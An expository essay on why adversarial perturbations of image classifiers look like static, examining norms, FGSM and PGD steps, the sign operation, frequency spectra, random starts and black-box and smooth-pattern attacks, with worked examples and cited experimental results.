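# Why adversarial perturbations look noisy, and whether the attack method is the cause

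## Adversarial perturbations and what it means to call them noisy

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that assign a picture a label such as "panda". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) called pictures altered in this way "adversarial examples". For every network and every picture they tried, they found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original by eye. Magnified and shown alone, the alteration usually looks like the static on an untuned television. The several explanations for this resemblance are hard to compare because researchers use the word "noise" to mean different things.

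### From pixels to a wrong label

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, the list has 150,528 entries. A classifier computes one score per label from these numbers and converts the scores into confidences that add up to 100%.

Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) describe these networks in *Convolutional neural networks* as learning features in a spatial hierarchy. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches it, producing a grid of activations called a feature map. Each layer has many filters, so it produces many feature maps, and the next layer applies its own filters to them. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed in *Feature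 Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that the feature maps of perturbed images tend to look noisy too.

Training uses a measure of the network's error, called the loss. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives a panda photograph 57.7% confidence for "panda", the loss is about 0.55. At 0.1% confidence, it would be about 6.9. The training program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight by working backwards from the output, layer by layer, which is called backpropagation. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

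The same calculation can continue one step further back, to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, which is the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value increases. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that training and attacking therefore use the same tool. Anything that makes it easy to work out how to correct the network also makes it easy to work out how to change the image so that the network gets it wrong.

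The standard illustration comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the input gradient, kept only its sign at each position, multiplied by .007 and added the result to the photograph. GoogLeNet labelled the new image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A change of .007 corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, so the two photographs look identical. The perturbation, printed between them, is visible as multicoloured static only because the figure amplifies it, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues note in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). GoogLeNet labelled the static alone "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

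### Budgets, attacks and adversarial training

Researchers define "small" by setting a perturbation budget, written epsilon, in some norm. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation δ is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²). The panda perturbation has an L-infinity norm of .007, which, spread over 150,528 values, gives an L2 norm of about 2.7. An L2 budget of 2.7 would also allow a very different perturbation that changes a thousand values by about .085 each and leaves the rest alone.

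The choice of norm affects how a perturbation looks. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) compared several norms and found square noise patterns under L-infinity and L2 budgets, but changes in only a few places under a budget that counts altered pixels.

The panda attack used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step of size epsilon in the direction of the sign of the input gradient. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps and moves the image back within the budget after any step that exceeds it. Xie and colleagues, for example, ran 30 steps of size 1 with a budget of 16 on a brightness scale of 256 levels.

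Both are white-box attacks, meaning the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the weights and can typically only submit images and observe the outputs.

The main defence is adversarial training. At each training step, an attack such as PGD uses the network's current weights to perturb the images. The network then learns from the perturbed images with their correct labels. A standard network is trained only on unperturbed images.

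### Three properties of static

The word "noisy" conflates three properties of television static. Its pixels are random, each independent of the others and of any network. It has high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness or colour changes within a pixel or two. And people cannot recognise anything in it.

Other patterns have only some of these properties. A checkerboard of single pixels has the finest grain an image can hold, but it is not random. Perlin noise, which is used in computer graphics to generate textures such as clouds, is produced with a random number generator but varies smoothly. *Guessing Smart* (2018) observed that most existing attack methods produced high-frequency patterns, and used Perlin noise to build black-box attacks from low-frequency ones.

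A smooth pattern can also be unrecognisable. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels, until only simple globs of colour remained. A person could not name the objects in the filtered pictures, but a network trained on them still got more than 30% right, so a picture that people cannot recognise can still contain information about its object.

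A very simple model can produce an unrecognisable perturbation too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which has just one weight per pixel, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The signs of the trained weights exactly determine the most damaging L-infinity perturbation, so computing it involves no randomness. They remark that a human would not readily connect the resulting pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7, although it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

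Perturbations can also work when they have visible structure. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, restricted their search to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random. They still found a perturbation that changed the label to "pineapple" without visibly changing the picture. This makes it more puzzling that an unrestricted search so often produces one that looks like static.

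### Measuring spatial frequency

Of the three properties, spatial frequency is the easiest to measure. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped waves, each with its own direction and spacing. For a perturbation δ on a grid of N by N pixels, the coefficient of the wave with u cycles across the image and v cycles down it is

F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ δ(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux + vy)/N)

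and |F(u, v)|² is the power at that frequency. The distance r = √(u² + v²) gives the overall frequency in cycles per image. On a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, the single-pixel checkerboard has all its power at one point, u = v = 16, the highest frequency available.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) measures the proportion of a perturbation's energy at each frequency. It transforms each colour channel to the frequency domain, averages the coefficients around rings of equal r, and divides by the total power. The estimates use an average of roughly 1,900 successful perturbations per model.

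The discrete cosine transform also splits an image into frequencies, but it uses only cosine waves. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) applied it to the derivative of the network's largest output score with respect to the perturbation. This measures which frequencies would change the output most, and these can differ from the frequencies a finished perturbation contains.

Such spectra are easier to interpret alongside those of natural images and Gaussian noise. Yin and colleagues show that natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies and that Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly. The noise still looks fine-grained because there are many more high frequencies than low ones. On a square grid, only about a quarter of the waves lie in the lower half of the frequency range both horizontally and vertically.

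Yin and colleagues then ran PGD on every image in a test set and averaged the spectra of the perturbations that succeeded. For a standard network, the energy was spread evenly across frequencies, much as in Gaussian noise.

This is good evidence of fine grain but not of randomness, because a single bright dot on a black background also has a perfectly even spectrum. The dot differs from static in how its component waves line up with one another, which a plot of power doesn't show.

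A perturbation also doesn't need fine grain to succeed. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures, with a PGD attack that restricted the perturbation to a chosen frequency band at each iteration. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the low-frequency, high-frequency and unrestricted versions were all highly effective.

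### Random noise of the same size

The direct test of whether a perturbation acts like random noise is to replace it with random noise of equal size. Szegedy and colleagues did this with three small networks for handwritten digits. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel made the targeted network misclassify every test digit. Gaussian noise of the same strength gave error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, compared with 2.0% to 2.1% on clean digits. Even noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, left about half of them correctly classified.

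Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the changes matters, apart from their size. FGSM with a budget of .25 fooled their standard digit network on 89.4% of images. They trained another network on digits in which every pixel had been moved up or down by .25 at random. These random patterns match the FGSM patterns in size under both norms and differ only in which pixels go up and which go down. This training hardly helped, as FGSM still fooled the network on 86.2% of images. Training on FGSM patterns lowered the error rate to 17.9%.

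Each small change to a pixel raises or lowers an output score by an amount that depends on the network's sensitivity to that pixel. When the signs of the changes match the signs of the sensitivities, the effects add up, and their total grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, n. When the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically grows only as √n. Random noise is therefore weaker by a factor of about √n, which is 388 for 150,528 values.

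Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of this for nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries between labels do not curve too sharply. To change the label, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one, where d is the number of input values. On ImageNet, that is roughly 400 times as long. In their example, both kinds of perturbation change the classifier's label from cauliflower to artichoke, but only the random noise is plainly visible. The contrast also appears in networks that predict brain responses to pictures. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found that random noise had minimal effect on standard models that were very sensitive to targeted perturbations.

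An adversarial perturbation therefore cannot be random in the sense of being independent of the network, but it can look almost random. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker restricted to a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions of the input space. The shortest successful perturbation there is only about ten times as long as the best one overall, which may still be too small to see. The random choice of dimensions determines nearly everything about this perturbation, but the small part the attacker controls is enough to change the label. A perturbation's appearance, and even its spectrum, are therefore poor guides to how much of it the network determined.

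### Where the appearance could come from

The fine grain and the lack of recognisable content still need an explanation. They could come from the search procedure, the way gradients pass back through the network, or what the network has learned.

If the search procedure makes perturbations look noisy, different attacks on the same trained network should produce different-looking perturbations. Researchers can test this by dropping the sign operation, changing the norm, or searching without gradients. The procedure certainly has some effect, since Yin and colleagues warn that a perturbation's statistics always depend on how the attacker constructs it. For example, an attack restricted to smooth patterns will return a smooth pattern. Attacks whose rules favour neither smooth nor grainy patterns are more informative.

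Backpropagation itself could add grain to the gradients. It runs through layers that skip positions or keep only the largest value in a patch, and that arithmetic might leave a texture in the input gradient regardless of what the weights encode. Any of three findings would support this explanation: grain in the gradients of an untrained network with random weights, a texture that repeats at the spacing of a particular layer, or a texture that disappears when someone alters only the backward calculation and leaves every prediction unchanged.

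To test whether the noisy look comes from what the network has learned, one would keep the attack and the architecture fixed and change the training data or the training method. If the perturbations then looked different, that would point to learning as the cause, and the case would be stronger if their patterns also predicted labels on ordinary images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes two versions of this view. In the first, the network has learned fine patterns that really do go with the labels but that people do not notice. In the second, training leaves the network's behaviour wrong in directions that ordinary images rarely test. Experiments can distinguish the two because the second version predicts perturbations with no useful content.

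More than one of these explanations can be true, and many experiments change more than one thing at a time. A different architecture changes both the path of the gradients and the patterns the network learns. Adversarial training keeps the same layers but changes the weights, which also affect the input gradient.

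## How a gradient attack builds its perturbation

A gradient attack turns the input gradient into a perturbation that fits a budget. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and it changes how the perturbation looks in ways we can calculate.

### The best step under each budget

Write x for the image, δ for the perturbation and g for the input gradient at x. If δ is small enough, the loss L is close to a linear function of the pixels:

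L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g·δ = Σ gᵢδᵢ

The sum g·δ is the first-order gain, and the attacker wants the δ within the budget that makes it largest.

An L-infinity budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever happens at the other pixels. The attacker can therefore maximise each term of the sum separately. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ, which gives the FGSM step:

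δ = ε · sign(g), with gain ε · Σ|gᵢ|

Under an L2 budget the pixels share one allowance, so a larger change in one place leaves less for the others. The gain equals ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos θ, where ‖·‖₂ is the L2 length and θ is the angle between g and δ. It is largest when δ points exactly along g and has the full length ε:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, with gain ε · ‖g‖₂

The L2 step is a rescaled copy of the gradient, while the L-infinity step keeps only the signs of the gradient's components. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier et al., 2019) uses a single formula to derive the linear increase in loss from each step, and its experiments suggest that this linear term dominates for the small perturbations studied.

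The choice of norm affects how the perturbation looks. The Lp norm of δ is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and the best step under it changes each pixel in proportion to |gᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 2 the power is 1, so each change is proportional to the gradient. As p grows, the power falls towards 0 and the changes approach the same size in every pixel. As p approaches 1, the power grows without limit, and at p = 1 only the pixel with the largest gradient changes. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) lists this step alongside those for p = 2 and p = ∞.

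Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, measured how values of p from 1 to 2 affect the sparsity and smoothness of perturbations. They attacked nine network architectures on four image collections and chose each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level. Some of their smoothness scores compare a perturbation with blurred copies of itself, since blurring changes a smooth pattern less. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and changing them smoothly. The usual values, 1 and 2, were suboptimal in most cases.

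### Four pixels worked through

For example, an image might have four pixels and gradient g = (0.9, 0.1, −0.05, 0.02). An L-infinity budget of 1 allows a perturbation of L2 length up to √4 = 2, so for a fair comparison the L2 attack gets a budget of 2. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the same conversion, multiplying the L-infinity budget ε by √d for an image with d pixel values.

| Step | δ | L2 length | Largest change | First-order gain |
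|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (1, 1, −1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.07 |
| L2 step | (1.98, 0.22, −0.11, 0.04) | 2 | 1.98 | 1.81 |
| L2 step shrunk to fit the L-infinity budget | (1, 0.11, −0.06, 0.02) | 1.01 | 1 | 0.91 |

The L2 step puts 98% of its squared length on the first pixel, while the sign step puts 25% on each of the four pixels, even though the fourth has only 1/45 as much effect on the loss as the first. At equal L2 length, the L2 step raises the loss about 70% more than the sign step, but it changes the first pixel by nearly twice the L-infinity limit. When it is scaled down to meet that limit, it raises the loss less than the sign step does.

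In a photograph, the sign step can hide structure because it discards the gradient's magnitude. If the gradient is strong on the panda and weak on the background, the L2 perturbation is faint over the background and the panda's outline may show. FGSM gives both areas the same contrast. It also moves each of a pixel's three colour values up or down by ε, so the perturbation contains only eight colours, unless some gradients are exactly zero. When a figure amplifies these colours around mid-grey, they appear as black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta and yellow.

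Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, treat the sign as a source of error and measure it by the angle between g and sign(g):

cos θ = Σ|gᵢ| / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

In the four-pixel example the angle is 54 degrees. For a gradient with many entries that follow a bell curve, it would be about 37 degrees. Cheng and colleagues replaced the sign in several multi-step L-infinity attacks with the gradient itself, scaled to the same L2 length, and cut off whatever exceeded the budget. This improved their attacks on black-box models by up to 27.5%. An L-infinity attack can therefore succeed without the sign, even though the sign is in theory the best single step.

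### What the sign does to spatial frequency

Taking the sign of a smooth wave gives it hard edges. Suppose the gradient is a sine wave with 3 cycles across the image. Its sign is a square wave, which is the sum of sine waves with 3, 9, 15, 21, ... cycles and relative amplitudes of 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, .... About 81% of the power stays at 3 cycles, and the rest moves to higher frequencies.

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* builds attacks that target chosen frequencies by filtering the gradient to a band before each step. With an L2 budget, the perturbation stays inside the band, but with an L-infinity budget, taking the sign of the filtered gradient moves some low-frequency content into high frequencies.

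Real gradients are more irregular than a sine wave. A result from signal processing, the arcsine law, covers the case in which the values follow a bell curve. As *Covariance Recovery for One-Bit Sampled Data With Time-Varying Sampling Thresholds* (2022) states it, if two values of such a signal have correlation ρ, their signs have correlation

(2/π) · arcsin ρ

Neighbouring gradient values with a correlation of 0.9 would thus have signs with a correlation of 0.71, and those with a correlation of 0.5 would have signs with a correlation of 0.33. Taking the sign makes neighbours less alike, which looks like grain. In the series expansion of the arcsine, ρ + ρ³/6 + …, the first term keeps the gradient's own spectrum and accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the power. The remaining 36% spreads more widely over the frequencies.

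Taking the signs leaves a correlation of 0 at 0, so if the gradient already has the even spectrum of static, its signs do too, and the operation adds no grain. Input gradients need not follow a bell curve, so 36% is only a guide to the size of the effect.

### PGD step by step

The linear approximation gets worse as the perturbation grows, so PGD recomputes the gradient as it goes. The version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard for L-infinity budgets runs as follows:

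1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient g at x + δ.
3. Replace δ with δ + α · sign(g), where α is the step size.
4. Project: set entries above ε to ε and entries below −ε to −ε, and keep x + δ within the valid range of pixel values.
5. Repeat from 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

For an L2 budget, the update in line 3 becomes α · g/‖g‖₂. If the perturbation is then longer than ε, the projection scales it by ε/‖δ‖₂, which leaves its pattern unchanged. An older variant in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) starts from the unaltered image and takes enough sign steps to reach the edge of the budget.

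Even without the sign operation, the L-infinity projection leaves most pixel values in the perturbation at the limit of plus or minus ε. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared three versions of PGD on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using an adversarially trained network and a budget of 8/255. After seven steps, 86.9% of pixel values were exactly at the limit with ordinary PGD, and 59.1% were with the raw gradient in place of its sign. The third version kept an unclipped running total of the raw gradients and applied the limit only when computing each gradient and at the end. It left 70.6% of values at the limit and was the strongest attack, reducing accuracy to 42.88%, compared with 43.19% for ordinary PGD. Removing the sign operation to see whether the noisy look goes away therefore still leaves most pixel values at the limit. Changing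 the budget to L2 is a cleaner test.

### What the random start leaves behind

PGD fills δ with random noise in line 1, before it computes any gradients. The noise is uniform between −ε and ε, and its L2 length is about 58% of the maximum the budget allows. How much of this noise remains in the final perturbation depends on how far the later steps can move each pixel.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the 256-level scale. If a pixel's perturbation starts at −8, it can rise by at most 14, to 6. If the gradient kept the same sign throughout, one pixel value in eight would stop short of the limit, and its final perturbation would still depend on its random start. For handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. Those steps add up to 0.4 across a range of 0.6, so a third of the values would stop short under the same assumption.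 Values whose gradient keeps changing sign can also end up well inside the limits.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, analysed a random start followed by one large sign step. They give the typical change per pixel value after a step of size α, as a root mean square:

√(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With ε = 8 and α = 10, the result is about 7. If the random start doesn't change the gradient's signs, only about 6% of the perturbation's squared length is random variation from the start.

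Pixel changes smaller than ε contribute little to the attack. Andriushchenko and Flammarion pushed every pixel change in the finished PGD perturbations out to the limit of plus or minus ε, then trained networks on the resulting images. These networks correctly classified 50.64% of test images under attack, compared with 50.48% after ordinary PGD training.

The random start has a larger effect on which perturbation the attack finds. If the loss were linear across the whole budget, every start would lead to the same perturbation, given enough steps. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD many times around the same images and found that the final losses were very similar, but the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another and about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. Some even pointed against the gradient at the original image. Much of the particular pattern in a PGD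 perturbation therefore depends on the random start, although the gradients shape it at every step. We can't tell from this whether the pattern will be grainy, because smooth patterns can also be at right angles to each other.

### Steepest ascent depends on the coordinates

The L2 step is the steepest way up only if distance is measured in pixel values. Suppose the attacker describes the image by another set of numbers z, with x = Tz for some matrix T. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Tᵀg. A step of size α along it changes z by αTᵀg, and so changes the image by

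α · TTᵀg

This direction is still uphill for the same loss, but it can look quite different from g. Optimisation researchers call the change of coordinates preconditioning.

Suppose g consists of two waves, one with frequency 1 and amplitude 1, the other with frequency 10 and amplitude 3. Suppose also that T divides each wave's amplitude by its frequency, which is roughly how amplitudes fall off in natural photographs. The gradient in z then has amplitudes 1 and 0.3. Turning the step back into an image divides by frequency again, leaving amplitudes of 1 and 0.03. The ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency amplitude has fallen from 3 to 0.03, so broad shading now dominates the perturbation instead of fine grain.

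The preconditioned step gains less than the ordinary step when distance is measured in pixels. Per unit of L2 length, it gains (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.03)/√(1² + 0.03²) = 1.09, about a third of the ordinary step's √(1² + 3²) = 3.16. When distance is measured in z, the preconditioned step gains 1.04 per unit and the ordinary step only 0.33. Each step is the best under its own distance measure, and neither measure comes from the network.

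In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) drew images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. Plain gradient steps had produced noisy images, so they used coordinates that scale the frequencies to have equal energy in natural images. They compared the steepest directions for the same objective under three measures of distance, and found that the scaled coordinates reduced high frequencies while the L-infinity measure increased them. They could not determine whether the scaled coordinates only speed up the search or lead it to different images, because changing coordinates does not move the peaks of the objective. In either case, the choice of coordinates affects the perturbation found by an attack that stops after 7 or 40 steps and has many nearly equal peaks within reach.

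*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) applies the L-infinity budget in frequency coordinates. Its attack takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, gives every wave the same amplitude while keeping its position, and transforms the result back. On CIFAR-10 classifiers, ordinary L-infinity perturbations looked like random noise to people, but the Fourier perturbations were concentrated around subtle details of the object. A single step of the Fourier attack has a perfectly even spectrum, but like the single bright dot, it doesn't look like static, because its waves line up on the object.

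A smoothness penalty works much like preconditioning. Suppose the attacker subtracts from the loss λ times the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels of δ. For a linear loss and an L2 budget, the best perturbation is, up to scale, g with each wave divided by a quantity that grows roughly with the square of its frequency, much as with TTᵀ. FGSM and PGD have no such penalty, so they don't penalise fine grain more than broad shading. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds a penalty that makes the perturbation smooth where the photograph is smooth.

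### What has to come from the gradient

Leaving out a smoothness penalty allows grain but cannot produce it, and the L-infinity budget cannot produce it either. A perturbation that is +ε over the left half of the image and −ε over the right half uses the budget as fully as a single-pixel checkerboard does. FGSM would return exactly that perturbation if g were positive on the left and negative on the right. A broad, blotchy gradient would give large patches with sharp borders. The perturbation looks like static only if the gradient itself changes sign every pixel or two.

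Taking the gradient's sign and projecting the perturbation can produce the full contrast, restricted palette and even coverage of the frame. These operations can also hide an outline that was present in the gradient's magnitudes, so the attack may cause some of the difficulty people have in recognising anything. The random start can add true randomness, mostly when the steps are few or small.

A single L2 step from the unaltered image uses no random start, sign operation or clipping of individual pixels (provided the image stays within its valid range), and the L2 norm weights all frequencies equally. The perturbation is the gradient g multiplied by a constant, so if it looks like noise, g does too. The cause then lies in the layers that the gradient passed back through or in what the network learned.

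## Attacks that search in other ways and what they find

Perturbations that look nothing like static can also fool standard networks. Researchers have found them by changing the search method while keeping the network the same. Some attacks search only smooth patterns, some don't use gradients, some move pixels around, and some take gradient steps in different coordinates. These results are evidence about the cause of the noisy look only if we know how large the perturbations are, because many different patterns can fool a network when large perturbations are allowed.

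### Keeping only the low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, attacked ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, a white-box method with no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. It minimises the sum of two terms, one for how much higher the network scores the correct label than any other and one for the perturbation's size, so it looks for a small perturbation that is just enough to change the label. In the restricted versions, the attack could use only the lowest horizontal and vertical frequencies.

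| Frequencies allowed in each direction | Values the attack can set | Success rate | Mean squared error | L2 length, relative to unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 0.0000278 | 1 |
| Lowest 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.0000694 | 1.6 |
| Lowest 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 | 2.4 |
| Lowest 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 | 2.4 |

None of the perturbations is visible in the photographs. Shown alone, they become smoother as the range narrows.

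An attack restricted to the lowest eighth of the frequency range in each direction controls only 1/64 of the values and still succeeds on every image. If those values were chosen at random, the result of Fawzi and colleagues for random subspaces would predict a perturbation √64 = 8 times as long as the unrestricted attack's. The actual perturbation is 1.6 times as long, so the restriction still makes it longer, but low frequencies are far more useful to an attacker than random directions.

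A formula in Dabouei, Soleymani and colleagues' *SmoothFool* (2019) explains where this cost comes from. Their attack first finds the nearest point at which the label changes and computes the gradient w that points across the boundary there. It then blurs w to get a smooth direction w̃, and moves the image along w̃ until it reaches the boundary. If the boundary is flat and the shortest way across has length D, the smooth perturbation has length

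D / cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and w̃. For a filter that keeps some frequencies intact and removes the rest, cos²θ is the share of the gradient's energy that survives. Keeping 10% of the energy makes the perturbation √10, or about 3.2, times as long. By the same formula, the factor of 1.6 in Guo and colleagues' experiment corresponds to a share of 40%. This is only a rough estimate, since an attack with many steps can find routes that a single gradient does not reveal.

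Dabouei and colleagues found extremely smooth perturbations for standard networks, including ResNet-101 on ImageNet. But they report that the gradient's high-frequency structure widens the angle θ between the gradient and the smooth step, often so much that the step pushes pixel values outside the valid range. Ordinary clipping would have put sharp edges back into the perturbation, so they had to add a clipping procedure that spreads each correction over the neighbouring pixels. They accept larger perturbations partly because smooth ones can be mistaken for shadows.

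Attacks can therefore fool these networks without fine-grained perturbations. But fine grain lets an attack succeed with a smaller perturbation, so it isn't just a side effect of the search.

Comparisons at equal L-infinity budgets mostly agree. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacked NASNet, a standard ImageNet network, with a PGD variant that carries part of each step over into the next. They used 1,000 images and a budget of 16/255, and restricted the perturbation to low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. Each restricted attack could use the same number of frequencies, for example 18.3% of the total. The low-frequency attack did better than the other three, so not every search space of that size works equally well. The unrestricted attack did better still.

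Sharma and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images. With a budget of 8/255 and 10 steps, the unrestricted attack succeeded on 54.6% of images. Restricting it to the lowest half of the frequencies in each direction reduced the success rate to 46.4%, and restricting it to the lowest eighth reduced the rate to 26.5%. Frequency makes less difference on vision-language models. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, at a budget of 8/255, low-frequency PGD succeeded on 79.0% of 400 samples and high-frequency PGD on 82.3%.

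Perturbations with the same budget can differ in visibility. Sharma and colleagues could see their low-frequency perturbations at 16/255, while the unrestricted ones remained imperceptible. *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks* (2020) likewise notes that people easily notice low-frequency perturbations even when the norm is small. Grainy perturbations are therefore harder to see, but this cannot be why FGSM and PGD produce them, because neither method contains any information about human vision.

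### Searching without gradients

A black-box attack can try out changes and keep the ones that help. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in random colours at the limit of the L-infinity budget. At each iteration it recolours a randomly placed square, again at the limit, and gets the network's new scores. It keeps the change only if the scores have moved towards a wrong label. The squares shrink as the search proceeds.

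On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of .05 and at most 10,000 queries per image, this attack never failed against ResNet-50 or VGG-16, another convolutional network, and failed on 0.3% of images against a third, Inception v3. The stripes and squares are easy to see in the finished perturbations.

Andriushchenko and colleagues then changed the proposals and attacked ResNet-50 again at the same budget. In one version, the image started with random colours instead of stripes, and each proposal altered pixels scattered at random, with independent signs. The resulting perturbation is built entirely from static, yet this version never failed either. It needed 393 queries on average, compared with 73 for the squares. They argue that squares work faster because a convolutional filter covers a small square patch, and a block of changes in one direction can fill the whole patch.

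The perturbation's appearance has to come almost entirely from the changes the attack proposes, because each query gives only one bit of information about the network, which is whether to keep or discard a change. In 73 queries the attack collects about 73 bits, while the perturbation has 150,528 values, nearly all of them at plus or minus the limit.

So little information is enough because the budget is so large. An L-infinity budget of .05 allows an L2 length of about 19, while Guo and colleagues' unrestricted white-box attack on the same architecture needed only about 2. With about nine times the necessary length available, an attack can succeed even if its pattern is a poor match for the network's gradient. The success of blocky patterns at this budget is therefore weak evidence about what the smallest perturbations look like.

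Some patterns work without any search. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018) used two kinds of computer-generated texture. They made one by passing Perlin noise through a sine function, which turns its smooth variations into winding bands. The other was Gabor noise, which adds up many copies of a small striped patch at random positions. They generated 1,000 patterns of each kind without querying the networks, along with 10,000 patterns of random signs, and added each pattern to 5,000 ImageNet images with an L-infinity budget of 16 on the 256-level scale. The table gives the percentage of images that each network misclassified with at least one pattern of a given kind.

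| Network | Perlin noise | Gabor noise | Random signs | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 55.7 | 25.9 |
| Inception v3 | 93.6 | 89.2 | 46.8 | 22.3 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 87.0 | 81.1 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 79.4 | 72.7 | 37.5 | 20.1 |

The random signs did much worse despite having ten times as many tries. The gap is also large for single patterns on Inception v3. The median random pattern gave an error rate of 27.0%, less than 5 points above the rate for unaltered images, while the median Gabor pattern gave 49.1% and the median Perlin pattern 57.7%. At the same perturbation budget, patterns with visible structure fool these networks far more often than random static does.

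Gabor noise fooled more images when its stripes were wider, while Perlin noise fooled more when its bands were thinner, except on the adversarially trained network. Some patterns seem to act as textures themselves. One Gabor pattern made Inception v3 label 37.8% of the fooled images "window screen", and Perlin noise often led to the label "brain coral". Most patterns, however, did not favour a particular label.

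Guo and colleagues found a similar advantage for smooth patterns in black-box attacks. They used the boundary attack, which starts from an image the network already gets wrong. It moves this image towards the original in random steps and rejects any step that would restore the correct label. Shrinking the perturbation to an L2 length of 12.27 took a median of 4,020 queries with ordinary random noise and 1,128 with low-frequency noise. They also tested an attack that estimates the gradient from random samples, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label with an L-infinity limit of 0.03. Low-frequency samples raised the success rate from 94.7% to 98.6% and nearly halved the number of queries.

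A black-box attack depends on random proposals, and a random smooth pattern is more likely to change the label than random static of the same size. A white-box attack instead uses the gradient, which gives it the right sign for every fine detail. This is why smooth patterns can help a black-box attack even though the smooth perturbation had to be longer in the white-box result. Guo and colleagues suggest that searches of the full image space usually end in high-frequency patterns because that space is so large and contains so many solutions. Their argument is consistent with the fact that most frequencies are high, but their experiments do not test it separately from the network's sensitivity.

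### Moving pixels instead of recolouring them

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, add no pattern to the image. Each pixel of their altered image takes its colour from a nearby point in the original, Δu across and Δv down. For small shifts, the change in a pixel's value x is approximately

δ ≈ Δu · ∂x/∂u + Δv · ∂x/∂v

which is the shift multiplied by the local slope in brightness. A plain wall stays exactly as it was, however its pixels move, and the largest changes occur at edges. Subtracting the original from the altered image would give something like a line drawing.

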